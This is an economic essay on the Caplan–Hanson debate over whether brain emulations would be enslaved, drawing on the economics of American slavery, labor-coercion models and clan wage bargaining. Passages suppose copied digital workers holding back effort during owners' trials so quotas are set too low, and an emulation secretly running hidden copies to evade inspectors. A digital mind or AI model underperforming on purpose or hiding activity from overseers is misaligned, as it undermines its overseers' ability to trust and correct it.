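The law treated running away as a defect too. Bourne explains that Southern law protected buyers of slaves better than buyers of other goods, partly because a slave's characteristics were hard to judge by inspection. South Carolina presumed that anyone sold at full price was sound. In Louisiana, sellers had to disclose any illnesses or "vices", which included a habit of running away. A buyer who could prove that an undisclosed illness or vice had existed before the sale could sue to cancel the sale or get compensation. These were called redhibition suits, and most of those in the Orleans Parish Court between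 1813 and 1846 concerned slaves, according to New Orleans City Archives' *Researching Redhibition Suits, 1813-1846*.

Two Louisiana Supreme Court cases show what buyers of enslaved people complained about. In *Gros v. Bienvenu* (1843), Justice Morphy describes a buyer who still owed money for a woman named Maria and her two young children, whom the seller had guaranteed to be free of vices. The buyer alleged that Maria drank and that she had already run away from the seller, who had collected her from jail and paid a reward for her capture. In *Buie v. Kendig* (1860), Justice Duffel recounts that a buyer took a man named Ben from New Orleans to a plantation in February 1857. Ben left several times without permission, and he drowned in the Boeuf River that June while trying to escape. The buyer sued for his money back, claiming that he had lost Ben through the "vice of running away".

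Louisiana went further and required a character reference from April 1829 to March 1831. The legislature passed the law because it feared slave revolts, according to Pritchett and Smith's *Sequential Sales as a Test of Adverse Selection* (2013). Anyone bringing a slave over the age of 12 into the state to sell needed a certificate from at least two landowners in the county the slave came from. The landowners had to swear that they had known the person for several years, and that he or she was guilty of no crimes, had a good moral character and was "not in the habit of running away". This looks much like the law that Caplan's owners would need. One planter's rebellious slave was a danger to other planters, and the legislature didn't let each buyer decide how much risk to take.

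Pritchett and Smith also tested whether hidden traits affected prices. They collected all 6,174 surviving records of slave sales in New Orleans in 1830 and found 833 pairs in which the same person was sold twice that year. In 52 of the pairs, or about 6%, the buyer had returned the person to the original seller. Some of these returns were over character, as when one trader took back several of the 35 people he had sold to a single buyer, who had found them "defective in body and character". Other returns had different causes, such as a sale that allowed a trial period.

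Removing the returns and the sales without usable prices left 568 pairs. Resale prices were 5.3% higher on average, after adjusting for the general movement of slave prices. This is surprising because owners had a good reason to resell anyone they discovered was lazy or defiant, so buyers should have been suspicious of resales and offered less. Professional traders made most of the resales, typically within days, so they had little time to learn about anyone's temperament. But prices also rose, by 5.9%, for the 128 people resold by other owners. Either hidden defiance didn't affect prices much, or buyers trusted the law to protect them from it.

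These proxies are reasonable evidence that buyers avoided people they expected to resist, but not that they paid extra for the most submissive, because no price or warranty distinguished merely reliable people from unusually obedient ones. Buyers did visibly pay extra for skill. They seem to have behaved like the buyer in the earlier model who sets a minimum for docility and then looks for ability, which sacrifices little ability if the minimum is modest. A workforce chosen this way would be less rebellious than average, but it needn't be robot-like.

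The runaway discount is also only a rough guide to the value of docility. Running away didn't depend on temperament alone, since an obedient person might run to rejoin a family that a sale had broken up. The prices also leave out part of the cost of control. Bourne describes how Southern states organized citizen patrols to keep order among slaves and catch fugitives, so an owner didn't bear the whole cost of a defiant slave and received only part of the savings from a docile one.

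The discount may also have little to do with how a runaway behaved at work. Suppose a slave earns the owner a steady amount each year and the interest rate is 10%, roughly what investors in slaves earned. Ignoring age and death, the slave's value is that amount divided by 0.10. If there is also a chance h each year that the slave escapes for good, the value is the same amount divided by 0.10 + h. Since 0.10/(0.10 + 0.15) = 0.4, a buyer who expected a 15% chance of permanent escape each year would pay 60% less, even if the person worked well until then.

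When Ben drowned, the buyer lost everything he had paid for. If an emulation escapes, its owner still has the template and can start another copy within minutes. But the owner might lose exclusive control of the template if the escaped copy found its own hardware and began selling the same skills for less.

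## What owners would lose by choosing obedience

A docile lawyer saves her owner money on guards and punishments, but she also has to be good at law. Hanson objects that Caplan's argument counts only the savings. In *Oarsman Pay Parable*, on Overcoming Bias, he compares docility to height. Tall workers can reach high shelves, but short ones fit into small tunnels, so one advantage of height doesn't show that an employer should want tall workers. An employer might like a lawyer who never questions orders, but that lawyer would also follow a mistaken order without objecting.

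Hanson argues that owners would lose a lot to resistance whether they tolerated it or prevented it, which gives free workers the advantage in both cases. If owned emulations rebel often and do serious damage, docility is valuable but slave labor is expensive. If owners prevent rebellion by copying extremely docile people, they get workers who are worse at thinking carefully, taking the initiative and persuading others.

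This argument works better against robot-like slaves than against slaves in general. In the earlier model, where an owner chooses from a million people, a worker noticeably more docile than average costs about $1.50 a year in lost output. If that much docility prevented most rebellions, the owner would avoid both of Hanson's costs and still have a worker with a personality.

Hanson considered a motive other than profit. People who enjoy dominating creatures they don't respect might force emulations to be extremely docile even if that made the emulations less productive. Caplan replied on Econlib with a simpler explanation, that docile slaves make more money. That reply makes Caplan's forecast depend on evidence about productivity, because an owner who wanted profit would mind losing output, unlike one who wanted submission for its own sake.

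### Scoring five pages

Caplan said that at least 90% of the details in *The Age of Em* were wrong if owners would copy and enslave the most robot-like people. Hanson didn't think docility mattered that much to most of the book, so he challenged Caplan to check five random pages.

In *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, Caplan goes quote by quote through five randomly chosen pages (189, 216, 241, 304 and 336) from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology, which make up about half of the book. He concludes that he doesn't know how to score the result, but is now more inclined to call Hanson "only 80% wrong".

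In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson tallied Caplan's verdicts on 23 quotes that Caplan had picked. He set aside four: one where Caplan objected to the word "participate", one Caplan said he couldn't judge, and two Hanson thought Caplan had misread. Caplan accepted seven of the other 19 and disputed 12, so by his judgment Hanson was wrong on 63% of them.

Part of the gap between 80% and 63% comes from how to count quotes that Caplan accepted with reservations. For three of the seven he accepted, his entire comment was "Very vague, but ok." Leaving those three out, on the grounds that a vague prediction is neither right nor wrong, gives 12 out of 16, or 75%.

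The larger disagreement is about docility. Hanson attributes six of the 12 disputes to Caplan's belief that emulations would be robot-like. Caplan writes, for example, that they would be disturbed by doing a bad job for their human creators, would have no reason to form clans, and would never make excuses. Excluding those six, Hanson puts his error rate at 31%. He traces two more disputes to Caplan's view that humans would own every emulation and so hold all the wealth forever. The other four, about computer security, the sources of innovation and the size of cities, have little to do with how workers are held.

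Caplan's premise sometimes supported the book. He thought that if emulations were robot-like, Hanson would be "even more right" that the new economy would quickly replace inefficient arrangements, and basically right that humans would live on safely as retirees. So the score mostly depends on whether the reader already accepts the premise, and the five pages contain no evidence for or against it.

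### What a trial can't tell an owner

Caplan's case for harsh treatment relies on owners testing a few copies to learn what all the others can do. Hanson's example of oarsmen illustrates how much this knowledge would help owners.

A boss who can watch each rower can whip or fine anyone who slacks. If he can see only the speed of the ship, he has to punish the whole crew or nobody. If he knows only when the ship arrived, threats and rewards give a rower little reason to pull hard, because weather and many other accidents also affect the arrival time. A test would show the boss how hard each man can row, but not how hard each man rowed on a given day.

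The same problem arises with a lawyer. Suppose 5% of carefully drafted leases and 10% of carelessly drafted ones end in a lawsuit, and the owner sees only the lawsuits. Taking care lowers the lawyer's chance of punishment by five percentage points, so the punishment has to seem at least 20 times as bad to her as the trouble of being careful. If a million copies each draft one lease carefully, the owner still has to punish about 50,000 copies that did nothing wrong. Better information about ability, which Caplan expects to prevent pointless punishments, doesn't prevent these punishments.

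Workers who know something about the job that their boss doesn't can get extra pay or slack, which Hanson calls an "information rent." He agrees that copying would shrink the rents from hidden ability. But a ship's captain also uses local knowledge to decide how to avoid storms and pirates, and whether to wait in port for more cargo. Hanson thinks that most rents in complex modern jobs come from such knowledge, and that copies would also come to differ as their training and experience diverged.

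Owners of emulations would have some new ways to monitor effort, though. An owner could save the lawyer's state before she starts drafting a lease, give the same job to 20 copies, and compare their drafts. This would separate luck from carelessness quite well. But it would cost 20 times as much in hardware, so the owner could do it only for a small sample of jobs.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2010) gives a formal model that happens to suit copied workers, because it assumes the employer already knows how productive the worker is and how much she dislikes effort. The employer first pays for "guns", which stand for guards, confiscated papers and anything else that makes it painful to leave. He then offers a wage if the project succeeds and a punishment if it fails. If the worker refuses, she gets her outside option ū, the value of the life she could have elsewhere,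 minus the harm g that he inflicts on her as she leaves. If she accepts, she chooses her effort a, which is also the probability of success. The employer can see whether the project succeeded but not how much effort she made.

If c(a) is how much she dislikes effort level a, and c′(a) is how fast that dislike grows, the wage for success in the employer's best contract is

w = (1 − a)c′(a) + c(a) + ū − g.

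The owner still pays for success, even though he knows the worker's ability perfectly, unless force has pushed the wage to zero. Caplan's claim that ignorance about ability is the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves therefore doesn't hold here. But his forecast could still come true if force against emulations were cheap enough, because the owner could then increase force, g, until the wage reached zero.

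The last term also explains whom employers threaten most. Each extra dollar of harm an employer can threaten lowers the wage by a dollar, but he saves that dollar only when the project succeeds. A $10 threat therefore saves him $5 on average if the worker succeeds half the time and $9 if she succeeds 90% of the time. Force is worth more against people who work hard, and also against people with poor alternatives, because they accept contracts that demand more effort.

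Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, reached a related result with a model in which the boss can't change the worker's alternatives. In this model, bosses inflict pain on workers whose alternatives are bad. Chwe uses this to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat children but not adults.

An owned emulation has very poor alternatives to working for its owner. If it escapes, it needs hardware to run on, and it may have to compete for work with a million copies of itself that its owner still controls. Both models therefore support Caplan on the use of threats, but they don't imply that the owner should look for docile people to emulate.

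Docility becomes more useful when workers can choose what to learn. In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that a coerced worker who gets better at her current job is coerced more and ends up worse off. She therefore has reason to neglect skills that only her owner can use, to learn skills that would help her elsewhere, and even to sabotage the owner's equipment.

In Caplan's trial, a few dozen copies work for their lives, and the owner sets everyone's quota from their best results. A copy that cares about the later ones would want to hold back. If all the copies reason alike, they might all hold back by about the same amount, and the owner would set the quota too low without finding out. Disguising the trial as ordinary work might prevent this. A docile template would also prevent it, because it would do its best when told to. That seems a stronger reason to want docility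 than the savings on torture that Caplan mentions.

The reluctance to learn is easier to overcome in emulations than in people, because an owner has to train only one lawyer before copying her. He could treat her very well during training, but the copies would remember that treatment and might be unhappy when it stopped.

### Jobs that need care

In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, the economic historian Fenoaltea (1984) classifies work by how much effort and how much care it requires. Hauling ore mostly takes effort. Tending a vine takes care, because a careless or resentful worker can ruin years of growth. Pain motivates effort well but not care, partly because frightened people are too agitated to do delicate work well. Fenoaltea cites an estimate that no more than 20 to 25% of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles.

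This fits much of what owners did. In the silver mines of late colonial Potosí, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. Even galleys sometimes had free crews, because the best arrangement of oars needed skilled rowers.

The value of the property a worker could damage also mattered. Fenoaltea estimates that a slave in the American South worked with about $200 worth of property that malice or neglect could harm, a quarter of the average slave's price. In a Roman vineyard, each slave tended land improvements that cost about five times as much as the slave. An emulation's price would be low, and one running a factory or a payment system could cause losses far greater than that price.

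Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain the same pattern differently. They suggest that careful jobs require job-specific skills, which coerced workers avoid learning. The two explanations would be hard to tell apart in a vineyard, but they have opposite implications for emulations. If the trouble is unwillingness to learn, an owner can solve it once by training the template. But if fear itself makes people clumsy, every threatened copy will be clumsy, even when the template is well trained. An engineer might find a tweak that reduces fear, but then the threats would stop working.

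Hanson expects most emulations to do desk jobs such as engineering or finance, according to io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. On Fenoaltea's account, whipping is poorly suited to such work. Hanson adds that angry workers find hidden ways to hurt a business and sullen ones spoil the mood of colleagues and customers.

Historians disagree about how far pain raised output even in cotton fields, which ought to be Caplan's best case. Enslaved people picked cotton much faster in 1860 than in 1800, and the real price of cotton fell by three quarters. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode credit new breeds of cotton that were easier to pick. *Correcting an Incorrect “Corrective”* (2015), a historian's reply to their argument, accepts that better seed contributed but calls torture the ultimate cause, relying on the testimony of people who survived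 slavery.

Some owners used the prospect of freedom to motivate skilled work. In *Manumission in Nineteenth Century Virginia*, Bodenhorn (2011) found that owners freed more productive slaves at younger ages, even though they had the most reason to keep them. He argues that productive slaves worked harder to buy their freedom because they had better prospects as free workers.

An owner of emulations could also offer freedom as a reward and lose very little. A Virginian who freed a blacksmith lost him, but an owner who frees one copy still has the template. The offer might not convince the copies, though, because a copy that has earned its freedom knows that its owner can restart the previous day's version and make it the same promise.

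Another way to get careful work is to employ people who feel bad about working carelessly. Ghatak and Wahhaj's *Motivational investments and financial incentives* models firms that can offer bonuses and also pay to increase a worker's discomfort at departing from a prescribed level of effort. A docile worker might already feel that discomfort. This is worth a lot in a job where someone can specify in advance what the worker should do. It doesn't help much when a lawyer notices a problem that nobody foresaw, because she has no instruction to feel bad about disobeying.

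### Stalin's nuclear scientists

As an example of terror producing complex work, Caplan cites Stalin's top scientists, who he says worked extremely hard "in the shadow of death" because they couldn't flee, and built nuclear weapons quickly. Hanson had answered that, according to research on motivating workers, threats of pain are useful only for the most routine physical labor, and that neither Stalin's nor Hitler's slaves were known for high productivity. Caplan replied that the research covers workers who are free to quit, and that the labor camps existed to crush enemies and didn't prioritize output.

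Both replies are reasonable, and the Soviet bomb shows that frightened people can do excellent physics. It's much harder to show that fear made them faster. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, using a design that closely followed an American one its spies had obtained. Its leading scientists also received money, houses and honors, and many believed that their country needed the bomb. The American team had built its bomb in about three years without threatening its physicists with execution.

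A further problem for Caplan is that Stalin needed the best physicists in the country for the project, not humble people who never questioned anything, and he threatened them because he couldn't count on their obedience. The example therefore supports coercing brilliant people rather than copying robot-like ones.

Owners of emulations could settle by experiment whether workers do more when threatened or when treated well. An owner could take 200 copies of one physicist, threaten half of them, treat the others well and see which group finished first. A profit-seeking owner would presumably run this experiment early on and adopt whichever treatment worked better.

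### Docile people at work

Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that the most productive people he knows aren't remotely robot-like, and he asked Caplan to name any worker or group that was. He also used dozens of articles on what predicts productivity when he wrote his book, and says none of them claimed that robot-like workers or tortured slaves were anything like the most productive.

The first part is weak evidence because the productive people an economics professor has heard of have usually had to promote their own work and argue with colleagues. An excellent but submissive accountant could work for forty years without any professor hearing of them. The absence of docility from the research literature is stronger evidence, though researchers may simply have measured other things.

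A commenter on Hanson's post about oarsmen cites the business writer Jim Collins, who reported that the best company leaders combined personal humility with strong professional ambition. The commenter takes this as evidence against slavery, since a slave who hates the firm won't adopt its goals. But a humble person who works tirelessly for the firm also has most of the traits Caplan asked for.

Hanson then tries to infer the productivity of docile people from the traits that go with "passivity", the heading under which he found docility. *The Future of Slavery* gives the direction of these relationships but not their size, which determines how much ability an owner has to give up to get docility.

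It's also doubtful that passivity is the right category for the obedience an owner would want. The words Hanson found next to "docile" include "dependent", which suggests someone anxious for reassurance, whereas an owner would want someone calm who does as she's told. The NEO, a widely used personality questionnaire, puts compliance under agreeableness and dutifulness under conscientiousness, and a person high in both needn't be neurotic. Moreover, a correlation describes people in general, and an owner who needs only one person can look for an exception.

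Studies of free employees can't fill this gap. People who hate taking orders tend to quit or avoid jobs with strict bosses, so they drop out of the data at the firms where docility would matter most. Supervisors often supply the performance ratings, and they may rate obedient employees highly for being pleasant to manage. Nobody in these studies faces deletion or has agreed to let an employer edit their mind. Caplan is right that such studies don't cover workers who can't quit, but he has no evidence either, because there are no personality test results for historical slaves.

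### How much there is to take

Even if coercion worked well, it might not pay. Hanson told io9 that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence, and that high wages enticed slavers. Fenoaltea likewise notes in a footnote that owning a worker is pointless if labor is so abundant that the worker produces no more than subsistence.

Suppose an emulation costs 100 a year to run and a free one earns 105. In a competitive market, a free worker's output is worth about what she's paid, so call that 105 as well. An owner pays no wage, but he spends 3 on supervision, and the coerced worker produces 3% less than the free one. Her output is then worth 101.85 and costs 103, so he loses 1.15 a year. In general, owning pays only if

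w(1 − ℓ) > c + s,

where w is the free wage, ℓ is the share of output lost to coercion, c is the running cost and s is supervision. With these costs, the free wage has to be above about 106.

At a wage of 400, however, which is the top of Hanson's factor-of-four range, the same owner makes 285 a year. He would still make a profit if coercion destroyed 70% of the worker's output. This table gives the owner's yearly profit with the same running cost and supervision:

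| Free wage | 3% of output lost | 20% lost | 50% lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 105 | −1 | −19 | −51 |
| 150 | 43 | 17 | −28 |
| 200 | 91 | 57 | −3 |
| 400 | 285 | 217 | 97 |

The claim that low wages remove most of the profit is true at the bottom of Hanson's range but badly wrong at the top. In the summary of his book, Hanson also writes that emulations usually fill jobs worth a few times their hardware cost. According to the table, slavery is profitable in these typical jobs unless coercion ruins the work.

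When margins are thin, the output an owner would lose protects workers more reliably than the cost of supervision does. An owner can use one surveillance system on a million copies, which brings the supervision cost, s, close to zero. Acemoglu and Wolitzky similarly find that when employers have to buy guns before they know whether they will get a worker, abundant labor makes the investment more worthwhile. But at a wage of 105, losing just 5% of output makes ownership unprofitable even if supervision is free. Customers could also make it unprofitable. A commenter on *The Future of Slavery* points out that if slave labor is only a cent cheaper on a $1,000 job, the slightest preference for buying from free workers is enough to shut it out.

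Hanson's view has some historical support. In 1970, the economist Evsey Domar conjectured that serfdom arises where land is plentiful and workers are scarce, because free workers would then be expensive. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, tested this on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757, and found that more land per worker did lead to more coercion on balance, though the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. Emulations would be plentiful, so by Domar's reasoning owners would have less reason to coerce them. But the study can only show how hard lords pressed their serfs, not whether cheap labor would have freed them, because all of the villages were in a society that already had serfdom.

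Hanson's survey of slavery is a less reliable guide because it put the slave share of the US South far too low. The historian Bradley Hansen points out that slaves were as much as 57% of the population in South Carolina and at least 25% in Tennessee. A workforce can therefore be mostly enslaved where the law allows slavery and the main crop suits slave labor.

Hansen also questions Hanson's suggestion that credit market failures might explain why owners didn't convert slaves' obligations into debts, since historians have described well-developed credit markets that financed slave purchases. If credit wasn't the obstacle, Hanson's other explanation looks stronger: full control was especially productive on plantations. This supports Caplan's argument, at least for simple work.

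Hansen's two further corrections matter less for emulations. He knows of no historian who treats indentured servitude as equivalent to slavery. He also disputes Hanson's estimate that 1 to 2% of slave children had white fathers, because when African Americans interviewed former slaves, as many as 10% said their father was white.

If slavery paid, it isn't clear who would get the money. Hanson told io9 that an emulation's wage would cover its hardware, its share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. An owner also has to pay for training, so that part of the wage isn't profit, but it's tiny when a million copies share the cost. In a mass occupation, most of the gap between 100 and 400 would have to come from a scarcity of available minds that can do the job.

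If emulated workers own themselves, a clan with a scarce skill keeps the extra income that skill earns, but if they are owned, that income goes to whoever controls the template. A law firm that rents enslaved lawyers from the template's owner pays roughly what they are worth and makes no special profit, just as a planter in New Orleans paid a price that already reflected what an enslaved person would earn for him. The firm might therefore hardly care whether its lawyers were slaves. Those with a strong interest in slavery would be the company that did the scan, a thief who copied the file, or a government that seized it.

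Their profits would also attract competition. If several owners held templates of similar quality, each would run more copies as long as a year of legal work sold for more than it cost, and the price would fall toward 106. Most of the benefit would then go to clients, as cheap legal advice, and to the owners of computers if hardware was in short supply.

At that price, slaves would face competition from free emulations, who need no supervision and lose no output to coercion. A free lawyer can undercut the slave owners by working for between 100 and 106. Some people might happily accept that, and Hanson expects a few to go further and let anyone copy them for any task. Slavery would survive this competition only if every free mind capable of the job demanded more than 106.

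## Which minds spread when emulations own themselves

The free lawyers who could undercut slave owners decide whether to copy themselves, so the minds that spread are the ones that are still willing to do so as wages fall.

### The lawyer who keeps agreeing

The lowest wage at which Hanson's contract lawyer agrees to be copied depends partly on how she feels about having more people like herself around. They would keep her company, but they would also compete with her for work.

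Whether an emulation chooses to copy herself also depends on what she wants from life. In the earlier example, the lawyers who insist on $60 a year might not want to start a life without free weekends and long holidays, while the one who takes $15 would be glad to exist for the work and some conversation in the evening. Her copies would outnumber theirs even if no employer compared their characters. Hanson concludes that falling wages would select for capable people who "value life even when life is hard".

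A person might accept $15 because she would be happy on it, or because she thinks a miserable life is better than none. Both kinds of people spread equally fast if they work equally well.

Something similar can happen among humans, but slowly. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a US religious group whose families averaged nine children for a century. If all their descendants kept wanting families that large, they would eventually outnumber everyone else, but each generation takes decades and some children grow up to want other things. A copied lawyer starts with all of her template's values and can begin work immediately. Caplan disagrees with much of the rest of Hanson's forecast but accepts this part. He wrote on Econlib that Malthus's model has been a colossal failure for biological humans for centuries, but "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software.

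The lowest reservation wage sets the market only among equally productive minds. Hanson adds in a footnote that the wages in his argument are per product, not per hour. If a mind has a reservation wage of r, costs c to run and produces q leases a year, the lowest price at which it can supply a lease is

max(c, r) / q.

Suppose c is $10. A lawyer who needs $15 a year and drafts 100 leases can sell them for 15 cents each. Another lawyer who would work for $10 but drafts only 50 has to charge 20 cents each, and loses the business despite accepting lower pay.

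The cost of hardware also limits how far selection favors self-denial. Among people who will work for their running costs, a willingness to accept even less gives no advantage, so the most able person wins. The fewer such people there are, the less able the winner is likely to be.

The same few minds could also spread from one trade to another. If no emulation is trained for a job, Hanson expects copies to train for it as long as the wage, minus the cost of training, is above the minimum they would accept. A clan of lawyers with modest needs could therefore also supply accountants.

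### Why selection stops short of maximal poverty

Hanson thinks that over many rounds of copying, selection favors whatever brings an emulation's lineage the highest long-term financial return, because money buys hardware for new copies. He doesn't expect the emulations who take over to be the ones who make as many copies of themselves as they can and live as poorly as they can.

Lineages that are reluctant to copy themselves lose out by this standard, and so do lineages that copy themselves because they like having many copies. Suppose a clan creates a new member who earns $10 and costs $10 to run. The member covers its running costs, but the clan never recovers the cost of creating it. A rival that spent the same money on training might raise the output of a thousand existing members. The first clan is larger for a while, but Hanson expects it to end up poorer and smaller than its rival.

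Leisure survives if it raises productivity enough to make up for the lost working time. Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, quotes a passage from Hanson's *The Age of Em* estimating that mental fatigue reduces performance by about 0.1% per minute of work and that rest restores 1% per minute. That implies about one minute of rest for every ten of work, so a clan that abolished breaks would lose money. Hanson expects selection to remove only "frills", the spending that doesn't add enough to long-term productivity. Children would probably count as a frill, because an adult copy is ready to work at once. He thinks the wish to have them may be the hardest human value to change.

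Attitudes to death would change too. A new copy would sometimes have a small chance of earning a lot and a large chance of running out of money and losing its hardware to someone else. Many people would refuse to create a copy with those prospects. Others would see the copy's end as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party, and Hanson expects these people to become more common.

They would readily risk their own copy's existence, but they would be very careful with the whole clan's money. Consider a venture with a 60% chance of doubling the money staked on it and a 40% chance of losing it all. A clan that stakes everything on one such venture ten times in a row has a 0.6% chance of surviving. A clan that divides its money among thousands of copies, each with its own independent venture, grows by about 20% a round and is roughly six times as rich after ten. In Hanson's economic terms,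 the selected values are close to risk-neutral in the long run but roughly logarithmic over short independent periods.

### The workers in *The Age of Em*

By 2016, Hanson was predicting that emulations would be smart, gritty, mindful, extraverted, religious, usually married, and at their best in the morning, as well as conscientious, agreeable workaholics. They might work 12 hours of each day they experience. He compares their ability to that of billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medalists.

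Most of this list comes from assuming that the people chosen for copying would have the traits that go with productivity today. This partly answers Caplan's complaint on Econlib (2016) that the book's predictions about emulations keep relying on typical human behavior, even though the book also insists that only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans would be copied. But some of these traits may be results of success. For example, a man may be married partly because his good salary made it easier to find a wife, and she would not be copied along with him.

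Hanson takes the habits of flattering bosses, criticizing them less and asking directly for things from people who get and keep power today. These habits suit a worker who is easy to replace. She can't safely refuse to work until her pay goes up, but she loses nothing by politely asking for a raise, and praising the boss takes little effort.

### Enjoying work and being unable to stop

The word "workaholic" covers two kinds of people who might both work 12 hours a day. Vandenberghe, Tziner and Acosta-Prado (2025), in *Exploring heavy work investment*, distinguish workaholism, an uncontrollable drive to work excessively, from work engagement, a positive state of vigor, dedication and absorption. A lawyer who is still at her desk at 10 p.m. because the contract interests her is engaged, while a colleague who stays because he feels guilty when he leaves is a workaholic. Taris and de Jonge (2024),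 in *Workaholism*, also define workaholism by internal pressure to work combined with very high effort.

The evidence that enjoyment goes with good work is fairly strong. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014) pooled 183 samples with 212,468 people from schools, workplaces and physical activities. Intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the task itself, correlated with performance at between 0.21 and 0.45. It better predicted the quality of work, while incentives better predicted the quantity. *Self‐Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes* (Hagger and McAnally Star, 2026) analyzed 192 studies and also linked acting from interest or personal values to better results at work, though the strength of the links varied by job type and country.

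These correlations are large enough to affect who gets copied. The best performer in a million people is about 4.9 standard deviations above average. If both traits follow bell curves, a clan or customer who chose that person on performance alone would get someone between 1.0 and 2.2 standard deviations above average in enjoyment of the work. The lower figure may be more realistic, because enjoyment mattered less where incentives were tied directly to performance, and Hanson expects emulations to receive more performance-based pay than workers do today.

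In 124 samples of employees, finding a job meaningful or valuable predicted performance even better than finding it enjoyable. This motive is useful for filling dull jobs. Few people could enjoy drafting their ten-thousandth standard lease, but someone might still do it carefully because she thinks tenants need good leases.

The results for compulsion are much weaker. Across 37 papers on employees, workaholism correlated with overall performance at 0.14. For core tasks, the correlation was 0.03 with working excessively and zero with working compulsively. For things like helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, the correlations were higher, at 0.28 and 0.18 respectively. Results vary widely between studies. In some, workaholics perform worse, and in others they perform much better.

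*All Work and No Play?*, an earlier meta-analysis in the *Journal of Management*, found that workaholism goes with perfectionism and an ambitious, impatient "Type A" personality but is generally unrelated to conscientiousness, so it isn't an extreme form of that trait either. A University of Georgia news release on the study, *All work and no play?*, reports that workaholism tends to harm both workers and their employers.

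Some of that harm might not apply to emulations. Compulsive workers wear themselves out over months and years, but an employer who starts a rested copy every morning doesn't keep any copy long enough for that to happen. Workaholism correlated with performance at 0.18 in studies that measured everything at once and at zero in the six samples that followed people over time, although with so few samples the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, short-lived copies would give an employer the early benefit of compulsion without the later decline, and clans would have less reason to avoid compulsive templates than firms have to avoid compulsive employees.

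Employers might also make workers compulsive without selecting for the trait. Taris and de Jonge conclude that personality is only weakly related to workaholism, and that high demands and a culture of overwork matter more. A clan could choose someone who enjoys the law, put her in an office where everyone stays until midnight, and copy her once she had picked up the habit.

### Holding out alone and holding out together

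Self-ownership lets workers refuse offers, but holding out for more money mostly keeps them from spreading. Beth loves drafting contracts but won't start until her pay doubles. If Ana is just as good and signs whatever offer she gets, the firm copies Ana. Beth can hold out only while Ana's copies are unavailable or worse at the job, and Ana can have another million copies.

A clan can do better if it alone has a skill, because it can limit its own copying to keep the price of its labor up. Hanson suggested in 1994 that families might recover what they spent on training by selling trained labor well above the cost of making another copy, as software companies do. In *The Age of Em*, clans also negotiate over labor as a unit and discourage members from competing with each other.

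How much this raises wages depends on how many clans can do the job. Suppose customers would pay $100 a year for the first copy of a lawyer and $1 less for each additional million copies, and that a copy costs $10 a year to run. Suppose also that each clan chooses how many copies to make, taking the others' numbers as given. With n equally good clans, the wage settles at

w = 10 + 90/(n + 1).

| Clans with the skill | Yearly wage | Copies working | Combined yearly profit |
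| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $55 | 45 million | $2,025 million |
| 2 | $40 | 60 million | $1,800 million |
| 5 | $25 | 75 million | $1,125 million |
| 10 | $18 | 82 million | $669 million |
| 100 | $11 | 89 million | $79 million |

With two clans, the wage is four times the running cost, the top of the range Hanson predicts. But the table may overstate the wage, because it assumes that each clan commits to a number of copies. If clans can make more copies in minutes and compete on price instead, two equally good clans are enough to push the wage down to $10.

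Restricting supply also makes a clan smaller. The single clan in the first row has half as many working members as a competitive market would support. In exchange, it gets about $2 billion a year, which it can spend on training or on copies in other trades. By Hanson's standard of long-term returns, that clan may do very well even though it looks less successful at first.

The arrangement depends on members who don't cheat. Suppose a member of that clan secretly makes 1,000 extra copies and keeps what they earn. Together the copies bring in about $45,000 a year after costs, and they lower everyone's wage by a tenth of a cent. Across 45 million members, that loss also comes to $45,000, so the clan as a whole gains nothing. But the cheat is $45,000 richer, and no other member has lost enough to notice.

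A clan that wants to bargain hard therefore needs members who accept its decisions about their own copying. They don't all need to be good at haggling, because the clan could train one excellent negotiator and copy her for each deal, while the members doing the legal work are as easygoing as Ana. Self-ownership may therefore favor clans that bargain without favoring minds inclined to bargain.

### Hughes's objection

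The bioethicist James Hughes wrote in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg* that he found Hanson's 1994 forecast repellent. Hanson came across the passage two years later and replied on a mailing list. Their exchange was published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). In it, Hughes asks how the forecast differs from a radical Social Darwinism that would eliminate any emulations "who might want minimum wage laws or unions" and keep the ones content to work for subsistence.

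Hanson answers that he was predicting this selection, not recommending it, and that preventing it would require large sacrifices. To keep wages far above the cost of an emulation, a government would have to stop the vast majority of emulations from ever existing. To prevent the selection, it would also have to severely limit how many copies anyone could make.

The first claim depends on how much demand falls as wages rise. If customers spent a fixed total on lawyers, raising the wage tenfold would cut the number of lawyers by 90%, and raising it a hundredfold would cut it by 99%. In the linear example above, a minimum wage of $40 would cut the number only from 90 million to 60 million. Hanson's answer is therefore strong against very high minimum wages but weaker against moderate ones.

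Hughes accepts that regulation would mean fewer emulations. He compares it to sending children to school, which gives parents less financial reason to have them. He also doesn't think merely possible people have rights, so he thinks preventing their creation wrongs nobody. Hanson thinks creating someone whose life is worth living is good, and that the lives a minimum wage prevents should count against it, though not decisively. Whether a reader supports the policy may depend mostly on this disagreement, which has little to do with economics.

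Hanson and Hughes also argued about enforcement. Hanson imagined an emulation called John Smith who wants to start a business with 10,000 employees. Hardware costs $1 a year for each emulation, and the legal wage is $100. John can pay $1 million a year, or he can secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. His copies presumably won't report him. Inspectors might have to check every computer in the world that could run an emulation efficiently, because one "free wage zone" would be enough to evade the law. Hughes agreed that this would take global governance, and thought better surveillance could make it affordable. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise wages by more than a factor of ten.

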